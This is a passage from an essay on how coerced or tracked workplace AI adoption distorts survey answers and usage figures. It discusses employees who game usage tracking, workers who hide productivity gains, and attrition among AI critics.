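Standard questions on continuance intention don't work well for employees who have to use AI, because those who want to keep their jobs will probably say they intend to continue. Their answers to Bhattacherjee's third statement, about wishing to stop, would be more revealing. Among the Chinese teachers described earlier, official expectations were associated with a slightly stronger intention to continue, but that could reflect obedience as much as approval.

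Some employers check whether staff comply. One Glassdoor reviewer in the insurance industry complained, "They're tracking and forcing individual AI usage seemingly company-wide." Tracking can make usage figures even less informative, because an employee who wants to look cooperative can ask a chatbot a few pointless questions and then do the work herself. The World Economic Forum has described employees who outwardly complied but found ways round their instructions, which suggests that some people resist quietly.

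Keum and Wang point out that workers may understate how much they use AI because they fear replacement or higher targets, while executives may exaggerate how widely their companies have adopted it. A worker who finishes in three hours what used to take a day may be given more work if she tells her manager, so she may keep quiet even if she strongly approves of AI. Conversely, a colleague who dislikes AI may claim to use it all the time.

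Other employees may leave. HCAMag reports that Glassdoor reviewers who viewed AI positively were 47% less likely to apply for other jobs in the month after their review. They may have been happier at work in general, since critics of AI also complained more about burnout and layoffs. But if critics do leave more often, a company that makes AI compulsory will gradually seem to win its staff over, even if nobody has changed their mind.
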